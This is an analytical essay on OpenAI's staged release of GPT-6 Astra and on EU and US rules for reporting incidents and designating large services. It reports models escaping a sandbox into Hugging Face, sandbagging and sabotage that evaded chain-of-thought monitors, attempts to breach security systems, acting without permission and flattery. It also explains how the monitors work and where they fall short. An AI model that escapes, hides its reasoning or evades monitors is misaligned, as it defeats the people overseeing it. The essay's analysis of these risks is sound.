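OpenAI's caution followed an accident it disclosed in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company responded by pausing some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

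In early August OpenAI also delayed Astra's release, because safety tests suggested that the model had reached "critical" hacking ability (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
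- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to qualify. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to exploit them. Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In trials led by security experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when someone opened a file in the browser.

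OpenAI used the delay to make the model harder to misuse. On a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyberattack assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters that check requests and answers. Still, the calculation shows why the number of strangers with access matters, even if a model refuses most harmful requests.

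### Who got Astra, and when

In an announcement quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI promised all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users access "over the coming days". OpenAI's release notes don't list the day each plan got access, so most of the dates below come from posts by OpenAI's staff and from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | OpenAI's own staff, under restrictions at first |
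| 3 September | A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak cybersecurity programme |
| 4 September | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, in ChatGPT's Work and Codex modes; Enterprise administrators had to turn it on |
| By 7 September | Pro, Business and Enterprise also in ordinary chat, under the name GPT-6 Pro |
| By the following week | Developers, through the API |
| 8 October | Free and Go users begin to get GPT-6 Luna, a different model |

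The first stage was short. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) reports that by the morning of 5 September in China, Sam Altman had announced access for all the paid plans in the table. That was about 30 hours after the first news reports of the launch. Some people waited longer because the announcement came before the model had reached every account. OpenAI had warned that the rollout to Plus and Business "could take a few days", according to it-daily's *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month*.

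Plus subscribers also got less than many had expected. They could use Astra in Work, which carries out longer jobs, and in Codex, which writes software, but GPT-5.6 Sol remained the best model in their ordinary chat window.

Large organisations could move to Astra more slowly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that Astra was off by default for these customers, even if they had previously chosen to receive new models early. OpenAI also suspended its two-week preview for administrators, and access did not turn on automatically after two weeks. An administrator could enable Astra for everyone or only for certain roles, such as the security team. Unlike with a default switch, nobody in an organisation moved to Astra until someone there decided to enable it.

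An employee with two roles may keep access to Astra even if only one of them allows it. An administrator who hears of a fault and turns the model off for one role may therefore leave some people in that role exposed to the fault.

OpenAI set a separate, much slower schedule for releasing Astra's full hacking ability. It first gave access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a tier of the programme for approved defenders. Blue covers work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking that repairs work. A second tier, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval and offers models trained specifically for security work, which defenders use to test attacks on systems they have permission to attack. Most people who got Astra on 4 September had the same model as the testers, but with stricter refusals.

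### An apology within hours

The first stage angered people who pay up to $200 a month for a Pro plan and were used to getting new models first. 鲍's *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车* describes complaints flooding the replies to OpenAI's launch posts. Altman apologised within hours for a "messy" rollout. He hoped subscribers would have Astra by the weekend but would not promise it.

That evening Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, announced that paying users would get one usage reset as compensation for each day they had to wait, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. A reset restores a user's usage allowance, and they could save it for later.

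The complaints may have cut the stage short, but a one-day stage also fits OpenAI's original plan, since one day is at the fast end of "the coming days". OpenAI may also have had the computers ready sooner than it expected.

The compensation probably matters more for future releases than for this one. It means that each day of delay uses computing time, which was already scarce. A four-week stage on the same terms would have required 28 resets for every paying user. If OpenAI had found a worrying fault on the second day, it would have had to weigh the fault against the computing time that each further day of delay would use.

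In *Clarification Needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Plus subscriber objected that OpenAI had promised Astra to all Plus users and then limited it to Work and Codex. The subscriber wrote that this was "not a complaint about rollout speed". OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger over the rollout by publishing a schedule for each plan on the first day.

### What 30 hours could achieve

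A company might restrict a release to give defenders time to repair their systems, to find faults in the model while few people use it, or to ration computing capacity. The purpose affects how long the restriction should last and who should get access first.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders should have the best AI before attackers use it on a large scale. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that OpenAI first released Astra only to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities.

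Thirty hours is enough time to scan a good deal of code, but rarely enough to confirm a flaw, tell the software's maintainers, write and test a fix, and get people to install it. OpenAI was still reporting the two V8 flaws when it published *Path to Astra*. Installation can take the longest, as it did on the Ollama servers.

Defenders gained more from what OpenAI did before and after the first day's queue than from the queue itself. On 10 August, 24 days before Astra's launch, OpenAI expanded Daybreak and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its previous model that refuses less security work. Defenders also kept an advantage after 4 September, because ordinary subscribers did not get Astra's most advanced hacking features. If the purpose was to prepare defenders, the limits on those features helped most and the queue added little.

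Ruberry compares the release with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, another model with restricted access. The most useful comparison would be the number of serious flaws that defenders found and repaired before other people could use each model. A week after Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reported that customers had used the model in its first few days to make chips run more efficiently, find discrepancies in financial statements and produce slide decks. OpenAI gave no count of security repairs.

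The first stage was also too small to expose most faults in the model. To take invented figures, if 500 organisations each had 100 people using Astra for 30 hours, that would be 62,500 user-days. A fault that produces one recognised report per thousand user-days would have been reported about 62 times. A fault that produces one per million, as in the earlier rollout example, would probably not have been reported at all. The users were also specialists, who would be unlikely to ask Astra about a medicine or a family quarrel.

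OpenAI looked for faults in Astra mainly by having its own staff use the model for weeks. It first ran alignment tests that could block a version from internal use. It then allowed only restricted use before making Astra widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Software monitored every task in which the model used tools and could alert people who could stop it. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards it released with the model. This is good evidence that the internal stage helped find and fix problems, though the public saw none of it at the time.

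There is also direct evidence for rationing. According to Notebookcheck, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that computing capacity was one reason for the staged access, because Astra is a very large model. After the first stage, subscribers on the $100 Pro plan were still limited to 50 messages a week with Astra in ordinary chat, and those on the $200 plan to 200. These limits also suggest rationing, since they save computing time but seem unlikely to stop a patient attacker.

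Limited capacity probably explains the 30-hour queue better than security does. A small first group makes sense under either explanation, but OpenAI released the model to everyone else long before the first group could have repaired much. Rationing can still reduce harm by accident, because it limits how much each person uses a faulty model.

### Monitoring Astra after release

OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring after the queue ended. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors every task in which an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, which takes a significant amount of computing. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can automatically stop a task if the model seems to be doing something nobody authorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while in the API the task stops.

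These checks can shorten both detection time and response time, since they may catch a bad action before it has any effect. They also work when migration is fast, because they cover the millionth user as well as the first. Asking users to review their own tasks avoids the backlog that a small team of human reviewers would face.

The checks are weaker because many users will want to get on with their work. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Someone who has approved ten harmless interruptions may approve the eleventh without reading it. Monitoring tool use would also miss a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which can appear in a conversation without tools.

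Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a more serious problem. The classifiers work partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

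In those tests OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide what it was doing. In other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. One of these other tests recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models extremely hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging about how often Astra misbehaves, but they don't measure how often the monitor would notice if it did. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by examining activity inside the model as well as its written reasoning.

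OpenAI also revised Astra's system card, its technical safety report, after release. On 9 September it added that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. By then, paying customers had been using Astra for more than two weeks. A longer first stage would have let more of them read the corrected report before they started.

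### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, partly because it sometimes acted without permission. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within what users authorise. One version's good behaviour is therefore limited evidence that the next will behave well.

Cancelling a model before release prevents any outside exposure to it, which a rollback cannot do. Users stayed on the models they had. OpenAI could also keep improving and selling other models in the family. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, starting with Pro users, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

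People's exposure to GPT-6 Astra grew even though the model had no successor. On the day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI also introduced "dots", agents that run on Astra, each with its own computer in the cloud, and keep working between conversations. OpenAI released them gradually to adults on two of its more expensive kinds of plan, at first excluding Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Because a dot can keep acting while its owner sleeps, a count of user-days would understate how much a faulty Astra could do.

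GPT-6.2 followed in November, at least three weeks before the planned default switch to GPT-6.2 Sol. Many people will therefore migrate on a date OpenAI has chosen, after others have selected the new model themselves. These early users give OpenAI some chance to find faults before the switch, though they are not a random sample of all users.

The same monitoring may not cover everyone who moves to a new model. OpenAI described its checks for unauthorised actions as a safeguard for "Astra-class models", and Sol is a separate model. If the checks apply only to Astra, most ChatGPT users will depend on older methods such as abuse classifiers and complaints. Sol may need less supervision if it is less capable of acting alone, but it will reach far more people.

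### Does competition punish a slow release?

鲍 argues that OpenAI's repeated troubled launches reduce subscribers' trust and give rivals an opportunity. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch, so anyone tired of waiting had alternatives. Delay may also do lasting harm. If early users are the most loyal, as some of OpenRouter's data suggest, a company that is months late could miss them.

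A delay of a day or two probably does little harm, because many people already use several assistants and can try a rival over a weekend without cancelling anything. Those who waited may not have missed much either. Willison quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better in coding. The complaints probably had as much to do with what OpenAI had led subscribers to expect as with what the model could do.

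OpenAI has also shown that it can resist the pressure to race its rivals. It delayed Astra for about four weeks in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and both decisions must have reduced its sales.

The pressure seems to affect whether a company delays before or after launch. Subscribers can't claim compensation for a model that isn't out yet, but from launch day OpenAI owed them compensation for every day they waited. That gives a company a good reason to do its cautious work in private, then move customers quickly once it has announced a model. Private testing is safer for the public in one respect, since nobody outside the company is exposed. But outside researchers and regulators learn less, and employees are a poor substitute for the model's eventual users.

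### Does restricted access favour large firms?

Staged access can also be unfair. The organisations that got Astra first were already in OpenAI's programme, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software probably was not. Large firms have staff to apply for approval and to fix the flaws the model finds. The model may refuse to help defenders who lack approval, and Axios reported in August that leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

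A 30-hour head start is too short to give a bank or a software company much commercial advantage. The objection is stronger when applied to the continuing limits on Astra's hacking ability, which could last for months. OpenAI would reply that an approved defender often protects other people too. If a large company finds and fixes a flaw in a browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who could never have joined Daybreak.

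That reply works well for browsers and operating systems, which a few large companies maintain for everyone, but less well for a hospital's old booking system or a small town's water controls, which nobody in the first group has a reason to examine.

OpenAI has begun to offer a partial remedy. Since 29 September, Codex Security Cloud has let customers scan their own code with Daybreak Blue models, which they can use only inside that service. The service investigates possible flaws and prepares repairs. A small firm can get some of the benefit without unrestricted access to a model that could be used to attack others, but it still has to set up the service, pay for it and have someone check the repairs.

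## Legal reporting deadlines and user thresholds compared with the speed of migration

OpenAI decided how quickly to release Astra. The law deals more with what happens after a release. Companies must report the most serious harm within 24 hours to 15 days, and services take on extra duties once they have enough users. Both kinds of rule are slow compared with a default switch, which can move everyone to another model in two days.

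### What companies have to report

In the EU, the duty to report falls on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a legal class made up mainly of the most capable models. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

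- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers have had this duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission can now fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

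The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does for companies that choose to sign it. Most of the relevant providers have signed.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The definition of a critical safety incident in California Legislature's *SB 53* covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
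- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that only certain dangers qualify.

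New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they aligned the law with California's. The two states will therefore probably treat much the same events as incidents, but New York's deadline for reporting them is far shorter.

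| Rule and type of incident | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: critical infrastructure | Provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Act's duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same | Same |
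| EU Code: death | Same | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days | Same | Same |
| California: critical safety incident | Developer discovers it | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| California: imminent danger of death or serious injury | Developer discovers it | 24 hours | Police or another public safety authority | Since January 2026 |
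| New York: critical safety incident | Developer determines that one has occurred | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

All of these deadlines start when the company learns of a problem, so a company that takes a month to notice a fault misses no deadline during that month. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other developers a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

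Reporting deadlines also depend on what starts the clock. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion is enough, as ALLAI (2025) notes for damage to infrastructure. In the December 2025 version of New York's law quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the 72 hours start when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates for three weeks before concluding that one has occurred would then have three more days to report it.

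### A fault that lasts five days

Suppose a provider begins moving all its chatbot users to a new model on day 0 and finishes on day 2. On day 3 it recognises that the model encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicines, and on day 5 it restores the old model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, followed a similar timeline.

The table shows the last day a report could arrive on time, assuming the provider also learns of the harm on day 3. The last two rows replace the medical fault with more dramatic faults.

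| What happens | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of people get bad advice, but the provider knows of no serious harm | No report | No report | No report |
| One person stops a medicine and needs emergency surgery | Day 18 | No report | Probably no report |
| One person dies | Day 13 | No report | Probably no report |
| The model permanently disables part of a power grid | Day 5 | Only if the damage is catastrophic | Probably the same as California |
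| The developer loses control of the model, which seriously injures someone | Day 18, or day 8 if there is also a serious security breach | Day 18, or day 4 if people are still in danger | Day 6 |

Only California's 24-hour warning is due before the fix. The EU's two-day report on infrastructure is due on the day of the fix, and the others are due later. A company can report earlier, and "without undue delay" might require it to, but a provider that takes all the time the Code allows will usually have fixed a five-day fault before reporting it.

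The medical rows also assume that the provider finds out early, but a family may not connect a death with a chatbot until someone reads the conversation weeks later. If the provider hears of it on day 40, the report is due on day 50, 45 days after the old model came back.

The deadlines are a smaller problem than the definitions of an incident, which may not cover the fault. Every definition depends on harm that has already happened or, in California's fourth category, on a model deceiving its developer, and none depends on how many people were exposed or for how long. By the earlier estimate, people used the flattering GPT-4o for about 800 million user-days, but that exposure alone would not have made the update reportable under any of these laws. Someone would have had to suffer serious harm, and the company would have had to connect that harm to its model.

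Flattery by a model could count as a reportable incident in the EU, where an incident need only lead "indirectly" to serious harm to health. California's law would be hard to apply because the harm is spread across millions of conversations. Fifty people in different cities who each make a bad decision might not count as a "single incident", and bad advice isn't clearly one of the dangers the law covers.

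Providers have some freedom in deciding what to report. According to Latham & Watkins, the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company with 500 complaints about strange medical answers and no confirmed injury could reasonably decide that it has nothing to report. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because a near miss may reveal the same fault as a crash. These rules mostly don't cover a kind of near miss for chatbots, a fault that millions of people encounter without a known injury.

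### Are reports meant to stop a fault?

A defender of the laws could answer that this test is unfair because reports are meant to help authorities learn from an incident and hold the provider to account. The immediate response is the provider's job, since it has the old model and can restore it. An official who hears about a fault on day 3 can't restore the model and may know less about the cause than the engineers do. Engineers who must write a long report that day also have less time to fix the fault.

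The Code's reporting schedule mostly suits incidents that a provider wants to end. A signatory sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It also wants providers to keep records before an incident occurs, since evidence can easily be overwritten before they learn of it.

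Reports under the Code include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the corrective action and the root cause. With enough reports, the AI Office could calculate detection and response times and compare providers. Outsiders now have to piece this information together from release notes and interviews.

California requires much less. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Counsel Stack. Developers need not report how many people used the model or how long the fix took. The public cannot request the reports. The Office of Emergency Services shares them with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reports. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, so a year could pass between an incident and any public account of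 it. During that time, a rival could keep offering a model with the same flaw.

The defence also assumes that the provider will act, but OpenAI probably left a milder form of the flattery in place for months after its rollback. An outside authority can help more with a problem like that than with a five-day emergency. The AI Office now has the power to demand changes, but it says it would try technical talks with providers first and use its formal powers only if those talks were not enough.

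Regulators can act faster when they don't depend on a company's report. Italy's data protection authority sent DeepSeek questions two days after the company's app topped the charts, though South Korea's authority took nearly three weeks to get downloads suspended.

### The 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data.

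A service reaches the user threshold in practice before it does so in law. Providers publish their user numbers at least once every six months. Each number is an average over the previous six months, calculated using the method in the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). The Commission must then designate the service, which has four months after that to comply.

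ChatGPT's search feature had about 11.2 million monthly EU users in OpenAI's October 2024 count and an average of 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. That average was below the 45 million threshold, but use was growing quickly, so the number for March alone was probably above it. The average for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million.

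OpenAI published that number in October 2025. Agence Europe reported that the Commission hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, but in April it was still assessing the figures, according to The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, about ten months after OpenAI published the number and perhaps 17 months after monthly use first passed the threshold.

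Part of the delay came from deciding whether a chatbot counts as a search engine, which the law defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. Before the designation, the search-engine category contained only Google Search and Bing, according to PPC Land (2026), so ChatGPT was the first chatbot in it. Other chatbots can come under the DSA as part of an already designated service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X.

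It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the conversational part. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also note that people who use search are only a portion of ChatGPT's users. But the Commission can investigate "any related system", and a faulty model that writes ordinary answers may also write search answers. The user count covers only search and had reached 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

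### From 5 million to 60 million users in a month

Suppose a chatbot that searches the web has had 5 million monthly users in the EU for at least six months. In March 2027 it has 60 million, and it keeps them. After *k* months at the higher level, its six-month average in millions is

(60*k* + 5(6 − *k*)) / 6 = 5 + 55*k*/6, for *k* up to 6.

The average is 14.2 million after one month and 41.7 million after four. It passes 45 million only in the fifth month, July, when it reaches 50.8 million. If the company publishes its figures after March and September, as OpenAI does, the duties follow on these dates:

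| Date | What happens | Time since the surge |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | The company publishes an average of 14.2 million; no new duty follows | 1 month |
| End of July 2027 | The average passes the threshold, but the company doesn't have to publish it yet | 4 months |
| October 2027 | The company publishes an average of 60 million | 7 months |
| December 2027 | The Commission designates the service, if it takes two months | 9 months |
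| April 2028 | The company has to comply | 13 months |
| August 2028 | Alternatively, the Commission designates it after ten months, as with ChatGPT | 17 months |
| December 2028 | The company has to comply, in the slower case | 21 months |

The two-month case is the online shop Shein, which reported 108 million users in February 2024 and which the Commission added to its list that April. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) cites Shein and another shop, Temu, as proof that the process is fast. That is fair for a law about lasting influence on society, but the listing came ten months after Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in June 2023, and a faulty AI model can be released and withdrawn in a week.

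The Commission can shorten the wait by asking for an updated number. If it asked on 1 August 2027 and again took two months, the company would have to comply by February 2028. Asking sooner wouldn't help unless the Commission could designate a service whose six-month average was still below the threshold.

A short surge might never bring a service under the strictest rules. If the same chatbot kept its 60 million users for only two months and then fell to 20 million, its average would peak at 33.3 million. An app that rises and falls as quickly as DeepSeek did in some countries could therefore expose far more than 45 million people to a fault while its average stays below that threshold. Enforcement adds further delay, as Temu received its first fine under these rules two years after its designation.

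None of these dates affects incident reporting under the AI Act. If the chatbot's model is already classified as posing systemic risk, the provider has had to report serious incidents since the model's release, whether the chatbot had 5 million users or 60 million.

### The user criterion in the AI Act

The number of users can help put a model in that class. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model's impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. One is the model's reach in the EU market, and the Commission presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

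A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's condition on capabilities, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* sets out. Reaching 10,000 business users does not itself start a deadline, because the Commission weighs reach in its own decision. In the example, 55 million consumers could join without adding any business customers, so the surge might not affect the presumption.

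Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest reach as a better measure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model, and propose that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the authority. They argue that a widely used model can do harm without being especially capable, because small biases in its answers add up across millions of people. They don't expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, but think its risks are "almost certainly materialising right now".

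In the example, monthly counts would show the surge in April 2027, six months before the DSA figure does. Counts for each model would also reveal default switches, which the DSA's totals do not. Monthly counts would still arrive too late to help during a five-day fault, but they would help an authority work out afterwards how many people had encountered it.

### Rules on how fast a company can release a model

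The Code comes closest to making wider release depend on monitoring. It gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, including gradual expansion based on post-release monitoring, but leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider. Signatories must also send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. According to Fisher Phillips, California requires developers to publish a report before release that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company can meet both reporting requirements and then release the model to everyone on the same day.

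Whether these reports are required also depends on what counts as a new model. OpenAI described its April 2025 release as an update to GPT-4o, although it changed how the model treated people. Another study in the same collection as Röttger and colleagues' work proposes classifying modified models as new based on changes in their behaviour. This rule could make such updates subject to the reporting requirements.

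The DSA also requires services that the Commission has designated to assess risks before introducing functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. A new kind of agent in ChatGPT might well qualify, but a new default model behind the same chat box is less certain to. The rule requires an assessment, not a slower rollout. ChatGPT's extra duties begin around the end of December 2026, about a week after its planned default switch to GPT-6.2 Sol.

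None of these requirements makes a provider pause at 1% or 10% of users until monitoring results are good enough, or notify an authority before every large default switch. A fairly simple notice rule could require the provider to tell the AI Office before moving more than, say, 10 million people in the EU to another model. The notice would state the share of users it plans to move each day and the conditions under which it would stop.

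Such a rule would need an exception for rollbacks, because a rollback also changes the default model. Under a compulsory three-day wait without that exception, OpenAI would have had to wait until the Wednesday after it recognised the fault, instead of the Monday, to begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The rule would also have to cover large changes to system prompts, routers and other settings.
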